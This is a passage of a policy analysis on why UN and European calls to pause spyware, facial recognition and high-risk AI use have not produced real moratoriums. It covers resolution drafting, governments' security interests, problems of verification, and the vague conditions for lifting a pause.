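The Council seeks consensus by choice, whereas the weapons convention under which states discussed autonomous weapons requires it. The Council often votes on investigations of particular countries, and it could pass a moratorium by majority too. Sponsors of thematic resolutions try to avoid a vote because a text without legal force depends on broad support for its authority. A divided vote can also weaken a resolution's value as evidence of customary international law. In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice, the UN's main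 court, accepted that General Assembly resolutions can help show that a customary rule exists. It found that the resolutions condemning nuclear weapons did not establish such a rule, partly because many states had voted against them or abstained.

When sponsors want everyone on board, reluctant governments have a good deal of influence over the wording, because a state that dislikes a clause can hold out for something milder even where it would lose a vote. The sponsors are also under some pressure themselves, since they are asking governments, including their own, to accept restrictions. More than 50 states sponsored the March 2025 draft, including Hungary, Mexico, Poland and Spain, where state agencies had used Pegasus. Poland had changed its government since then. The others may have sponsored the text sincerely, but they would have found it much harder to sponsor one that their interior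 ministries could not accept.

Diplomats also reuse wording that other governments have already accepted, because it doesn't have to be renegotiated. This helps explain why "refrain from or cease" appears in resolutions of both the Assembly and the Council. Campaigners do the same. ISHR asks states to "refrain from or cease" using technology that poses undue risks. This is a sensible way to get a request into a resolution, but it means that even some of the groups most worried about surveillance ask for less than Bachelet did.

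### Changes on the record

Negotiators needed 12 informal sessions to agree on the text of resolution 58/23, according to ISHR, and some states then proposed amendments to weaken it. An early draft referred to "transnational repression", the term for governments pursuing their critics abroad. By 28 March, the draft instead described "repressive activities conducted abroad by States", and the final version also left out the original term. ISHR objected that governments also act through proxies, which the new wording does not mention.

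It is less clear which governments wanted the changes. Forum Menschenrechte's *FMR Bericht zur 58. Tagung des UN MRR* (2025), by a network of German human rights groups, connects the many sessions with hostility to activists in Geneva at the time. China, for example, tried to stop a critical speaker from addressing the Council. This evidence is circumstantial and does not show that China proposed any particular amendment.

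There is no comparable record of governments striking out a moratorium. The informal meetings have no official minutes, so an early draft may have called for a pause that one or more delegations asked to remove. But the drafters may well have never included one, because they expected it to prevent consensus. The second explanation better fits the reuse of agreed wording, though it is an inference. Comparing the High Commissioner's reports with the resolutions shows that the request changed, but not who changed it.

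### The first resolution on AI alone

When Türk asked governments for red lines and independent verification on 7 September 2026, states were bringing competing AI proposals to the same Council session (Arete News, *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’*, 2026). On 6 October, the Council adopted resolution 63/15, its first detailed resolution solely on AI and human rights. Egypt led the initiative, according to Shorouk News (2026).

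Yuval Shany, an international law professor who used to chair the Human Rights Committee, analyses the UN resolution on AI in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law?*. The resolution had 13 co-sponsors from four UN regions and passed without a vote. States reaffirmed that international law applies to AI from design to use. They agreed to consider human rights when they write their own AI rules and to take "appropriate measures" against harm, taking account of different national circumstances. Shany welcomes the resolution but concludes that it "falls short in several ways".

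A Swiss news agency report, La Télé's *IA : le Conseil des droits de l'homme alerte sur les risques humains* (2026), describes the resolution in stronger terms, as requiring human control over decisions that involve AI and a ban on any application that does not respect human rights. Such a ban is stricter than a moratorium on paper, but in practice it has the same weakness as the surveillance clause in 54/21. Conduct that violates human rights is already illegal, and a government that believes its own system is lawful has nothing to ban.

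Civil society groups at the session made more specific complaints in a joint statement published by ISHR. They regretted that harm from AI-enabled surveillance and the effects on freedom of assembly and association were "not sufficiently addressed", and they wanted stronger language on groups that already face discrimination. They welcomed the attention to economic and social rights, the environment and the concentration of AI's wealth. Shany's list of rights that the resolution treats as at risk partly supports their complaint, since it includes privacy, free expression and participation in public affairs but not peaceful assembly.

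This gap is striking because Bachelet's 2020 call concerned facial recognition at protests. Every Council member let the text pass, and attributing the gap to Egypt's leadership because of how Egypt treats protesters would be speculation.

### Can repeated soft wording build a norm?

Supporters think these resolutions can influence law over time, though they do not expect any single one to stop anything. Baltazar and Martins acknowledge that the resolutions are not binding but argue that they express a strong political commitment and "carry significant normative weight". ARTICLE 19 describes 58/23 as building on existing international standards on spyware. On this view, each resolution gives lawyers and campaigners a phrase to quote, later drafters treat the phrase as settled, and a legislature or court may eventually adopt it. The right to privacy went from a non-binding declaration to a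 binding treaty, although this took 28 years.

The wording became stronger for a while. In October 2023 the Council acknowledged only that some applications "may not" be compatible with human rights law. By April 2025 it was asking states to stop using and transferring such technologies, and it had named spyware.

Events in late 2026 are less encouraging for this view. Resolution 63/15 disappointed surveillance campaigners only 18 months after the Council adopted its strongest wording on the subject. In November, Norway took a resolution on human rights defenders and technology to the Assembly's Third Committee, which deals with human rights. The Assembly had adopted its resolutions on defenders by consensus at every session but one since 1998. This time states voted, with 167 in favour, according to ISHR. Argentina, Belarus, Israel and the United States voted against, while China, Russia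 and North Korea were among the eight that abstained, according to Pozirk's *Belarus among four countries to vote against human rights defenders’ safety* (2026).

The 167 to 4 vote suggests that sponsors can give up consensus and still keep the support of most governments, although a vote on AI governance in another Assembly committee eight days later was much closer. But Israel is home to NSO Group, and the United States had led the 2024 resolution that contained the "refrain from or cease" clause. It is unclear from the votes whether either government objected to the surveillance passages or to something else.

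More than 100 organisations had lobbied for the November text. In ISHR's *Civil society call for support for the resolution on human rights defenders* (2026), they assured governments that the text's provisions "do not establish new human rights standards or obligations" and only clarified how existing duties apply to new threats. Such clarifications can still build a norm slowly, since courts often develop the law by applying old rules to new facts. A pause is much harder to reach this way, because it would require governments to stop doing things they believe the existing rules allow.

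## Why governments protect their own surveillance powers

Many of the governments that negotiated these resolutions own the surveillance tools that Kaye and Bachelet wanted them to pause. The security explanation for their reluctance has four premises. First, governments are the main buyers and users of surveillance technology. Second, the technology mostly harms people inside the state that uses it, so other governments have little reason to offer anything in exchange for restraint. Third, a state cannot prove that it has stopped using the technology without exposing its intelligence work. Fourth, a state that stops alone loses a capability that others keep.

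Each premise is at least partly true, but they do not all apply to the same activity. Facial recognition in a railway station affects a country's own residents, and the police could switch it off without revealing any secrets to a foreign government. Hacking a foreign minister's phone harms another state, which then has a reason to bargain. The explanation works best for spyware, because a government can use the same product to watch its own residents and to spy on other states.

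### How many governments use the tools

NPR's *What we know about how the U.S. government uses spyware* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, estimated that about 100 countries had access to spyware and other tools that could break into British devices. In 2023 the NCSC had counted more than 80 countries that had bought spyware over the previous decade. According to The Record's *More than 80 countries have purchased spyware, British cyber agency warns*, it based that earlier count on classified intelligence as well as industry, academic and public sources, so outsiders cannot fully check it. The market has probably grown, but it is unclear by how much, because the 2026 figure counts countries with access to these tools, while the 2023 figure counts countries that bought spyware.

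The researchers Steven Feldstein and Brian Kot reached a similar figure using only public sources. In 2023 they found that at least 74 governments had contracted with private firms for spyware or digital forensics since 2011. Their count is broader than spyware because it includes forensic tools, which typically extract data from a phone that the police already hold. They classified 44 of the governments as autocracies and 30 as democracies, so a pause would have to overcome resistance in both groups.

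Feldstein's index of AI surveillance listed 64 countries with facial recognition systems in 2019 and 78 in a 2022 update. The index records whether a country has a system, not how many cameras it runs or whether their use is lawful. The 2022 figure is probably too low by now.

The most capable commercial spyware goes mostly to states, so the states that would have to agree to a pause are often customers themselves. Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes a wider market for hacking tools in which criminal groups also buy access to other people's systems.

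The security explanation fits governments that own spyware better than those without it. If about 100 countries have these tools, roughly 90 of the UN's 193 members do not. A moratorium would take away nothing those governments have today, yet very few of them have asked for one. Some may want to keep the option of buying spyware later, others may not want to quarrel with a larger ally over it, and many may not care much about the subject.

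### Who is harmed

Spyware often turns up on government critics' phones. *Spyware found on devices belonging to prominent Serbian critics as elections loom* (Otto, 2026) reports that researchers found Pegasus aimed at prominent Serbians weeks before parliamentary elections. The confirmed and suspected targets included a university rector who backed the country's protests and a prosecutor who had investigated a Belgrade property development linked to Donald Trump. NSO Group, which makes Pegasus, says it sells only to government agencies, but an infected phone does not by itself identify the client.

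In an arms control agreement, each side benefits from the other's restraint, because fewer missiles in one country make the other safer. A promise to stop spying on domestic critics gives foreign governments no comparable benefit. They may welcome it on principle, but they are unlikely to give up a capability of their own in return.

Governments have nonetheless signed human rights treaties that limit their own powers. The political scientist Andrew Moravcsik argued in 2000 that new democracies were the main supporters of binding human rights rules in postwar Europe, because they wanted to constrain less democratic successors. Something similar could happen with spyware when a party whose members were targets comes to power. In Poland, the government that took office in December 2023 investigated its predecessor's use of Pegasus. In March 2024 it joined a US-led statement on countering the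 misuse of spyware, but the statement does not ask governments to stop using spyware.

A stronger objection is that foreign leaders are targets too. In May 2022 Spain's government disclosed that Pegasus had infected the phones of Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez and his defence minister in 2021. In March 2023 American officials said that commercial spyware had targeted, or was suspected of targeting, at least 50 US government personnel in ten or more countries. If any government that can afford such spyware can read a prime minister's messages, every government has a reason to want less of it on the market.

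Spyware is still a threat to governments. In November 2026 Germany confirmed that members of its parliament and government officials were among the people Apple had warned about possible spyware attacks, though nobody had confirmed an infection (IBTimes UK, *Apple Issues iPhone Spyware Warnings in 99 Countries*, 2026). In October, researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab linked an advertising vendor to spyware, and US senators responded by renewing calls to ban targeted advertisements on government devices (Starks, *Senators say targeted ads are a security risk*, 2026).

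The senators' proposal shows why governments facing the same threat do not automatically agree to restrain themselves. A government can protect its officials by securing their phones, suing or sanctioning a vendor, or blocking an advertising network, without giving up its own spyware. Spain's example suggests that being a victim does not necessarily lead a government to support a pause. Within days of the disclosure about Sánchez's phone, the head of the country's intelligence agency told a closed parliamentary committee that the agency had, with a judge's approval, hacked the phones of 18 people connected with the Catalan independence movement.

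Iran's conduct also complicates the claim that the harm stays at home. In September 2026 the UK and its allies exposed spyware that Iranian state actors were using against dissidents, activists and journalists (NCSC, *UK and allies expose spyware used by Iranian state actors*). The NCSC's head had said in April that Iran was almost certainly using cyber activity to support the repression of people in Britain (SOFX, *NCSC CEO Warns “Cybersecurity Naivety” Must End*, 2026). Countries where exiles live therefore have a direct interest in restraint. But the pause on sales and transfers that the UN experts proposed in 2021 would not affect a state that makes its own spyware.

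### Costa Rica's exception

In April 2022 Costa Rica became the first state to call for an immediate moratorium on the use of spyware until governments had adopted rules that protect human rights. Its call went further than the one UN experts made in August 2021, which did not cover use.

Supporters of a pause can reasonably cite Costa Rica as proof that a government may put rights ahead of surveillance powers, but it is weaker evidence that other governments would do the same. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948 and has no large foreign intelligence service, so it had less to lose than Spain or the United States. It also hosts the Inter-American Court of Human Rights and has long made human rights and disarmament part of its foreign policy.

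No bloc of states formed behind the proposal either. In March 2023 Costa Rica was one of the first 11 governments to sign the US-led statement that Poland later joined. The signatories promised to set limits on their own use of commercial spyware and to prevent exports to likely abusers. Costa Rica may still have supported a moratorium, but the agreement that other governments were willing to join was about responsible use.

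### Proving that a state has stopped

Even if governments wanted a mutual pause, each would need a way to verify that the others were complying. Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this need is the main obstacle to arms control, because monitoring has to reveal enough about a state's weapons to show that it is complying, but not so much that it threatens the state's security.

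An example with invented numbers shows how this can prevent an agreement that both sides want. States A and B are considering a promise not to hack each other's officials. Inspectors would examine a share *t* of A's hacking systems, from 0 (none) to 1 (all), and would have a probability *t* of catching A if it cheated. B will sign only if *t* is at least 0.6.

The inspectors would also see things the agreement allows, such as the software flaws A exploits and its operations against terrorists or other countries. Suppose the agreement is worth 10 points to A and full exposure would lose it 25. A signs only if 25*t* ≤ 10, or *t* ≤ 0.4. No value of *t* satisfies both states, so they go on hacking each other, although both would prefer an agreement if inspections did them no harm.

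If A lost only 15 points from full exposure, it would accept inspection of up to two-thirds of its systems, so any share between 60% and that limit would work. An agreement therefore depends on whether the least inspection B can accept is below the most A can tolerate. Greater distrust raises B's minimum, and more valuable secrets lower A's maximum. In a real agreement, B would face the same calculation about its own systems.

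Coe and Vaynman's main model differs slightly in that only one state arms, and inspection is dangerous because the other state can gain an advantage from what it learns. In an appendix, they allow both sides to arm and find that the main results still hold. They tested the theory on Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, the arms competition between the great powers in the interwar years, and the Cold War. By their estimate, these three cases account for almost 40% of all global arming over two centuries. Their evidence concerns weapons, so applying it to spyware is an extension, though a fairly natural one.

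*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) explains that the best kind of inspection would show only whether a state was complying. Satellites came close to this during the Cold War, because they could count missile silos without showing how the missiles worked. Spyware has no equivalent of a silo, because an agency can run it from ordinary servers. The agency can also keep a copy after its contract ends.

Permitted software is also hard to distinguish from forbidden software. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) study how technology with both civilian and military uses affects cooperation between states. If inspectors cannot easily distinguish the two uses, they have to look more closely, which exposes more secrets. A program that tests a company's phones for weaknesses may exploit the same flaw as one that spies on a journalist. To tell them apart, inspectors would need to know who the target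 was, and agencies protect that information more than almost anything else.

Rivals sometimes accept inspection. Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) explains why some agreements between adversaries have intrusive verification and others minimal transparency, according to New Books Network's summary. Vaynman finds that uncertainty caused by domestic political change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make agreement possible. So the trade-off makes a deal on spyware unlikely in ordinary times but does not rule one out permanently.

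Outsiders can also detect some spyware without inspecting anyone's intelligence service. In early 2025 WhatsApp found that an attacker had targeted about 90 of its users with Graphite, a tool made by the Israeli-founded company Paragon Solutions. Citizen Lab and Italian prosecutors later confirmed that Italian journalists and activists were among the targets, according to NPR's *DHS says ICE has 'no relationship' with spyware maker Paragon Solutions* (2026). A treaty could build on this work by funding forensic laboratories and requiring phone companies to share what they find. Such evidence can be used to identify a violator, though it often doesn't show which government was responsible. It also cannot prove that a state has stopped, because the spyware may have erased its traces or nobody may have examined the right phone.

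The Italian case suggests how governments would respond to inspectors. Paragon told the newspaper Haaretz that it had offered to help Italian authorities determine whether somebody had used Graphite against a journalist. The authorities declined, and Paragon said it ended its contract with Italy's intelligence agencies as a result. If Italy did not want its own supplier to check, it would be unlikely to admit inspectors from other countries.

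Secrecy is a much weaker excuse for refusing to pause facial recognition than for refusing to pause spyware. Police use facial recognition in public places, mostly on their own residents, and a domestic regulator or court can check whether they have switched it off. Even with spyware, a government that wanted only to protect its own citizens would not need to satisfy foreign inspectors. The trade-off between secrecy and verification matters most when states pause in return for each other's restraint, and they have little reason to make such a deal if all the harm is domestic.

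### What a state loses by stopping alone

If a state stops spying on foreign officials while its rivals continue, it learns less about them than they learn about it. An international pause could solve this problem if every state kept to it, because each would give up an advantage but face less espionage in return.

Police use is different, because a drug squad that can no longer read encrypted messages loses evidence whether or not police in other countries have stopped too. This is a serious problem for calls for a global moratorium, since governments usually justify buying spyware as a way to catch terrorists and serious criminals. They would need a reason to pause even if other countries did not, for instance that other methods work nearly as well or that the abuses are too serious to tolerate.

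The main counterexample is the United States, which restricted its own use of commercial spyware without waiting for a treaty. In March 2023 President Joe Biden issued Executive Order 14093, which bars federal agencies from using commercial spyware that poses a significant security risk to the United States or a significant risk of misuse by a foreign government. The order gave vendors a reason to be careful about their other clients, since they could lose American contracts over a scandal abroad.

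But the order was not a pause. *Spy Games*, by the US law firm Crowell & Moring, points out that it does not cover spyware the government makes itself or mention use by state or local authorities. Federal agencies can still buy a commercial tool if they determine that it does not pose a significant risk. The United States has some of the world's most capable government hackers, so it gave up much less than a country that depends on private vendors would have. The order is better evidence that a government can restrain itself when it loses little by doing so than that it will give up something it needs.

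Its later history concerns mainly one agency, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which belongs to the Department of Homeland Security.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2024 | ICE signs a $2 million contract with Paragon's US subsidiary |
| October 2024 | The Biden administration halts work on the contract to check whether it complies with the order |
| August 2025 | The Trump administration lifts the halt |
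| December 2025 | The US Treasury lifts sanctions on three people linked to Intellexa, the maker of the spyware Predator |
| 20 January 2026 | ICE closes out the Paragon contract |
| 1 April 2026 | ICE's acting director tells lawmakers that he has approved a commercial spyware tool |
| May 2026 | The department says ICE has no relationship with Paragon or the company that bought it |
| July 2026 | Senator Gary Peters asks ICE why it bought spyware |
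| August 2026 | Two lawmakers ask a congressional watchdog to review federal hacking |

The Trump administration was able to buy spyware without revoking the order, which remained in force, at least formally. ICE, the agency that wanted the spyware, certified its own compliance. In the April letter, Todd Lyons, then ICE's acting director, told lawmakers that the agency complied with all of the order's requirements and that investigators would use the tool to disrupt foreign terrorist organisations and fentanyl traffickers.

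An American firm's purchase of Paragon may have made this easier. Cooper Quintin, a technologist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that the sale let ICE get around the order's restrictions on foreign-controlled spyware but did nothing to prevent abuse. An American owner may well reduce the risk that a foreign government learns whom ICE is watching, but the tool is just as intrusive for those people, and protecting them was only part of the order's purpose.

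It remains unclear which product ICE uses. The digital rights group Access Now says ICE told Congress it had used Paragon's tools in drug cases, but NPR reports that Lyons did not name the tool in the letter. The department would not tell NPR whether agents could still get Paragon's products through another company, and said it would not "confirm or deny" law enforcement methods. CBS News' *Sen. Gary Peters wants ICE to explain why it bought spyware* says the software ICE bought can secretly take control of a phone and collect its messages, photos and location.

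*Lawmakers seek watchdog review of federal hacking of Americans* (Starks, 2026) reports that Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Greg Casar asked for the watchdog's review partly because the government publishes annual reports on wiretaps but not on its hacking. They also wanted it to examine cases in which federal officers had used hacking tools for personal or other unauthorised purposes. Wyden and Casar belong to the legislature that funds the law enforcement agency they were asking about, and a foreign government trying to verify an American pause would start with far less access than they have.

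Feldstein told NPR that US policy under Biden had been a "high-water mark" for pressure on the industry and that "erosion" had begun. The order survived a change of government, which counts in favour of unilateral limits. However, its effect depended on agencies' willingness to judge a tool too risky, which changed with the administration.

### National security in treaties and codes

When governments write rules on surveillance and AI, they usually include a national security exemption, which keeps the state's security activities outside the rules. The European Union's AI Act has one, and the Act also lets police use live facial recognition in public for certain serious purposes, such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack.

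The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is a useful example because it also mentions a moratorium. The Council of Europe, a 46-member organisation separate from the EU, runs the European Court of Human Rights. Its members negotiated the convention with other countries, including the United States, Israel and Japan, and opened it for signature in September 2024.

Article 16 obliges each party to assess the need for "a moratorium or ban or other appropriate measures" on certain uses of AI. This moves the idea of a pause from a UN recommendation into a treaty, but Article 16 would legally bind the states that join only to make the assessment. The duty applies to uses that the party itself considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, and the party may choose a milder measure than a pause.

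Under Article 3, parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, but those activities must still be consistent with international law, including human rights obligations. The convention does not cover national defence.

Suppose a country joins the convention and its police run live facial recognition in railway stations. If the government considers this incompatible with human rights, it has to assess whether to pause it. But if the domestic intelligence service runs the same software on the same cameras to look for foreign spies, the government can treat that use as outside the convention. A court could still apply the right to privacy to both uses, but the clause on moratoriums would cover only the police use.

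The convention needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members, to come into force. By mid-2025 more than a dozen states and the EU had signed it, but it still lacked the required ratifications. Signing alone does not oblige a government to carry out the assessment.

Governments have accepted the word "moratorium" even where it could affect them. The convention can cover ordinary policing, welfare and border control, which are among the areas that worried Bachelet most. The exemption shows that governments were unwilling to open the powers of their armed forces and intelligence services to discussion.

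The Pall Mall Process deals directly with spyware and other commercial hacking tools. Britain and France launched it in London in February 2024 to bring together governments, technology companies and campaigners. At a conference in Paris in April 2025, more than 20 states supported a voluntary code of practice that asks them to use such tools lawfully and proportionately, supervise the agencies that have them, control exports and help victims.

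The code starts from the position that governments have legitimate reasons to use these tools. A state can follow the code and still buy more spyware if it has proper rules and oversight. Bachelet and Kaye wanted the safeguards to come first, whereas the code lets governments keep using the tools while they introduce safeguards.

This could still protect people if governments changed their behaviour. *International Cybersecurity Thermometer inches higher in 2026*, from the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a coalition of technology companies, cites the first outside assessment, a study by the Economic Security Council of Ukraine and the Ukrainian parliament, which found little evidence that the signatories had done so. Spyware companies or their infrastructure were still present in seven of them, including France, Germany, Italy and the United States.

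That second finding is weaker than it looks, because the code does not ask states to expel spyware companies. A year is also a short time to change procurement rules or pass an oversight law. But the code has no inspectors or penalties, and outsiders could not tell a government that had secretly tightened supervision of its agencies from one that had done nothing.

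## Why "until safeguards are in place" is hard to comply with

All four UN calls would end the pause once governments had safeguards in place, but none defines those safeguards precisely enough for a government to know when it has met them. This makes it hard for even a willing government to comply. The vagueness is probably not the main reason governments kept using the technology, though. In 2023 the European Parliament set much more specific conditions for spyware, with a deadline, and the deadline passed without anyone officially checking whether governments had met them.

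### How each call would end the pause

A conditional moratorium needs a scope (the technology it covers) and a lifting condition (the fact or finding that ends the pause). It may also have a triggering condition (the fact or finding that starts the pause). For example, a city might promise to switch off any camera system that a court finds discriminatory until the vendor corrects the fault. The scope is camera systems, the court's finding triggers the pause, and the correction lifts it.

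The UN calls have no separate trigger. Kaye wanted the pause to begin immediately, and Bachelet's 2021 pause on AI would apply to any system that counts as high-risk. The lifting conditions vary more than the common talk of safeguards suggests:

| Call | Scope | The pause lasts until |
|---|---|---|
| UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of opinion and expression, June 2019 | Surveillance technology | "human rights-compliant regulatory frameworks are in place" |
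| Bachelet, June 2020 | Facial recognition at peaceful assemblies | States have safeguards, including five that Bachelet cited again in 2021 |
| Special rapporteurs and a UN working group, August 2021 | Surveillance technology | States have robust regulation |
| OHCHR, September 2021, recommendation on AI | AI systems that "carry a high risk" for human rights | "adequate safeguards to protect human rights are in place" |
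| OHCHR, September 2021, recommendation on biometrics | Remote biometric recognition in public spaces | Authorities can show that they meet privacy standards and that the technology has no significant accuracy or discrimination problems; states have carried out the five recommendations from 2020 |
| OHCHR, September 2021, paragraph 45 | "potentially high-risk technology" | "it is ensured that their use cannot violate human rights" |

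Kaye's condition concerns the law, so a state could meet it as soon as its parliament passed adequate rules, whatever its police did afterwards. The condition for biometric recognition also concerns how well the technology works. Paragraph 45 is far stricter than either. No technology could meet its literal terms, since police can misuse even an ordinary camera, so the pause would in effect become a ban. Bachelet presumably did not intend this, because the same report treats bans and moratoriums as different measures.

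The 2021 report is also inconsistent about its scope. "Potentially high-risk" includes a new program that nobody has tested, whereas a system that "carries" a high risk sounds like one whose risk somebody has already established. A police force would have to keep the new program switched off under the first wording, but could start using it under the second and wait for someone to object.

More specific wording was available at the time. In July 2021, ARTICLE 19's *Joint open letter by civil society organizations and independent experts*, which Kaye also signed, listed minimum conditions for lifting a moratorium. States would have to pass laws that included safeguards and gave victims a way to seek a remedy, refuse contracts to companies that had served abusive clients, and join international work on standards, including standards on who must never be targeted. The letter called for a halt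 to the sale, transfer and use of surveillance technology, but its conditions mention only sale and transfer. It also did not say who would decide whether a state had done enough.

### A minister who wants to comply

A minister who wants to follow Bachelet's 2021 recommendation on high-risk AI might ask officials which of the government's systems to switch off. These could include live facial recognition in railway stations, software that flags possible benefit fraud, a program that predicts which prisoners will reoffend, and another that schedules hospital appointments.

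Facial recognition is easy to classify, because Bachelet named it. The other systems all belong to sectors where OHCHR considers the stakes particularly high, which include criminal justice, social protection and health care, but the appointment scheduler is unlikely to threaten anyone's rights. OHCHR also notes that there is no generally accepted definition of AI. Its own working description, computers that "complement or replace specific tasks otherwise performed by humans", could include a spreadsheet that ranks benefit claimants by a fixed formula. An official who wants to keep the fraud software can therefore argue that it is not high-risk, or that it is not really AI.

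The minister next asks which safeguards would be adequate. OHCHR lists many, including impact assessments, human supervision, public registers of AI systems, independent audits, explanations for people affected by a decision, and privacy laws enforced by independent authorities. It does not say whether a state needs all of these before it can lift the pause, or how good each must be.

The biometric test has the same problem, because OHCHR sets no error rate below which accuracy problems stop being "significant". It warns that even small error rates can do great harm when authorities use AI on a large scale. If the station cameras scanned 100,000 people a day and wrongly flagged one in 1,000, police would stop 100 innocent people a day. A system that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 would still produce ten false alarms a day, or 3,650 a year.

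Someone also has to certify that the safeguards are in place. OHCHR wants independent oversight and mentions privacy authorities, consumer protection agencies, sectoral regulators, anti-discrimination bodies and national human rights institutions, but it doesn't give any of them the authority to end the pause. If the privacy authority approves the fraud software and the anti-discrimination body objects, the minister has to choose between them, even though his or her own government runs the system.

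There is no deadline for any decision. Under the "unless and until" wording, a system already under the pause stays off until someone decides otherwise. But a system that nobody has classified as high-risk keeps running, so a ministry that wants to keep its software has a good reason never to begin the assessment.

### A more precise clause and what it would cost

A version for live facial recognition might read as follows, with invented figures:

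> From 1 January 2023, public authorities shall not use live facial recognition in public places. An authority may resume use once the national data protection authority has published a finding that a statute permits the use, that the system wrongly flags no more than one person in 100,000 in an independent test, that no ethnic group, age group or sex faces more than twice the error rate of another, and that anyone it flags can complain to a court. The data protection authority shall decide within 12 months of an application, and the pause continues if it does not.

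This version would give the minister an answer to every question, at least for one technology. Each addition would also lose some supporters.

Naming a domestic assessor is relatively easy, but in some countries it would achieve little. For example, the European Court of Human Rights does not regard Hungary's data protection authority as an effective overseer of secret surveillance, because of limits on what it can investigate. An international assessor would be more credible, but governments would be much less willing to accept one. The German Marshall Fund's *A Struggle for Fundamental Rights* warned that national agencies would probably see wider investigative powers for Europol, the EU's police agency, as an intrusion on their sovereignty. Those agencies belong to countries that already share courts and a legislature, so a UN assessor would presumably meet even more resistance.

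A numerical test would lose support on both sides. Police forces whose systems fail it would object. So would campaigners who oppose facial recognition in public however accurate it becomes, because the test would allow the use of any system that met it. The campaigners may prefer the vague wording because it does not commit them to accepting the technology later.

A start date is less divisive, and the UN resolution on driftnet fishing had one. But it puts pressure on countries that have the cameras and no competent regulator, and a government that misses the date fails publicly.

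Specifying what happens if the regulator does not decide would probably lose more support than any other addition. If the pause continues, police chiefs will say that an underfunded office can ban their equipment by doing nothing. If it ends automatically, a government can understaff the regulator and wait 12 months. Bachelet's "unless and until" suggests the first option but is ambiguous enough that people who disagree about the default can support the same sentence.

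### The European Parliament's conditions for spyware

The European Parliament has tried setting precise conditions. After the Pegasus revelations, it set up a committee of inquiry, known as PEGA, which spent more than a year investigating spyware in the EU. The committee adopted its recommendation in May 2023. The European Parliament's *Recommendation to the Council and the Commission* (2023) records that the full Parliament approved it in June by 411 votes to 97, with 37 abstentions.

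To continue using spyware, member states had to meet four conditions by 31 December 2023, which Killeen (2023), in *EU Parliament calls for ‘de facto moratorium’ on spyware*, sets out:

- fully investigate all alleged abuses;
- have rules on spyware that comply with European law, including the standards of the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law;
- commit explicitly to involving Europol in investigations of illegitimate use;
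- repeal export licences that break the EU's rules on technology with both civilian and military uses.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, was to assess compliance and publish its conclusions by 30 November, even though the states had another month to comply. Saskia Bricmont, a Green member of the committee, called the result a "de facto moratorium". It had a clear scope, a named assessor, a test and a date, and its wording implied that a state that failed the conditions should not continue. Its main similarity to the UN calls was that it was not binding.

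Some of the conditions were less exact than they look. The Venice Commission had published standards on surveillance in general, but it was still preparing its report on spyware in November 2024, almost a year after the deadline. The Parliament also did not define what counted as a full investigation. Even so, a minister would have found these conditions far easier to apply than "adequate safeguards".

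The Commission did not carry out the assessment. On 23 November 2023, a week before it was due, the European Parliament's *Resolution on the lack of legislative follow-up by the Commission* (2023) complained that there had been no formal response in more than five months and repeated the request, naming Cyprus, Greece, Hungary, Poland and Spain. The European Commission's *Suite donnée à la résolution non législative du Parlement européen* (2024) replied that the Commission had no investigative powers, no access to the relevant files and no competence to judge whether national security was at stake in particular cases, and that it could only examine existing national safeguards.

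This is a good reason not to judge individual investigations, but it is a weak reason to assess nothing, because the second condition concerned national safeguards, which the Commission had just said it could examine.

The governments' own record is mixed. Mildebrath (2024), in *Setting spyware standards after the Pegasus scandal*, a briefing by the Parliament's research service, found "uneven" progress by November 2024. Mildebrath measured national laws mainly against a longer list of standards in the same recommendation, so the briefing is not a verdict on the four conditions, but it covers much of the same ground:

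| Country | Position in November 2024 |
|---|---|
| Greece | Had reformed its surveillance law in 2022, before the recommendation. People watched on national security grounds could ask to be told only after three years |
| Spain | Had announced a reform of its official secrets law. At least 47 people who said they had been targets lacked the information they needed to seek a remedy |
| Hungary | Had made none of the legal changes that the Parliament requested. The justice minister, not a judge, authorised the use of Pegasus |
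| Poland | Had a parliamentary inquiry under way and a draft law requiring the authorities to notify people within a year after surveillance ended |

Poland did the most, but its change of government probably mattered more than the wording of a recommendation from Brussels. Even Poland, according to Mildebrath, did not seem to have invited Europol to investigate, although this was one of the easiest steps on the list.

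Progress since then has been slow. Rijtano (2026) interviewed victims in five EU countries for *Spied on by governments with Israeli spyware* and found that those in Spain and Hungary still could not get basic information because the authorities cited national security. In February 2026, a Greek court convicted four executives linked to the maker of Predator, the first criminal conviction of its kind in Europe. Their sentences are suspended pending appeal, and the people who ordered the surveillance have not been identified. *Despite Spyware Attacks on Its Own Officials, EU Response Falls Short* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) reported in October that the European Commission had still not proposed legislation on spyware misuse.

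Bricmont told Rijtano that "nothing has been done". This is too harsh on Poland, and the EU did adopt a media freedom law that restricts spyware use against journalists. But none of this amounts to the pause that the Parliament's wording implied for states that missed the deadline.

The PEGA case is fairly strong evidence that precision alone does not produce a pause, but weaker evidence that precision is useless, because the recommendation was not binding and spyware is the technology that governments guard most closely. Precise conditions might do better in a statute or for a technology that matters less to intelligence services. Even here, they let the Parliament name five states, point to a missed date and make the Commission explain itself in writing. Nobody can do the same with Bachelet's call, which set no deadline.

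### The case for broad wording

OHCHR had reasons to write broadly. It described its 2021 report as a "snapshot" of a changing field and expected AI to need new safeguards as it developed. A list of banned products from September 2021 would not have covered chatbots such as ChatGPT, which appeared the following year, but the phrase "AI systems that carry a high risk" can. A numerical accuracy test could also become outdated, or encourage vendors to build systems that pass the test but perform badly on the street.

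Legal systems differ as well. In Spain, a Supreme Court judge authorises hacking by the intelligence agency. Greece relies on prosecutors in national security cases and on judges in criminal ones. A single UN procedure for 193 states would be wrong for many of them. OHCHR expected national legislators to fill in the details, and said that regulation should be "specific enough to address sector-specific issues".

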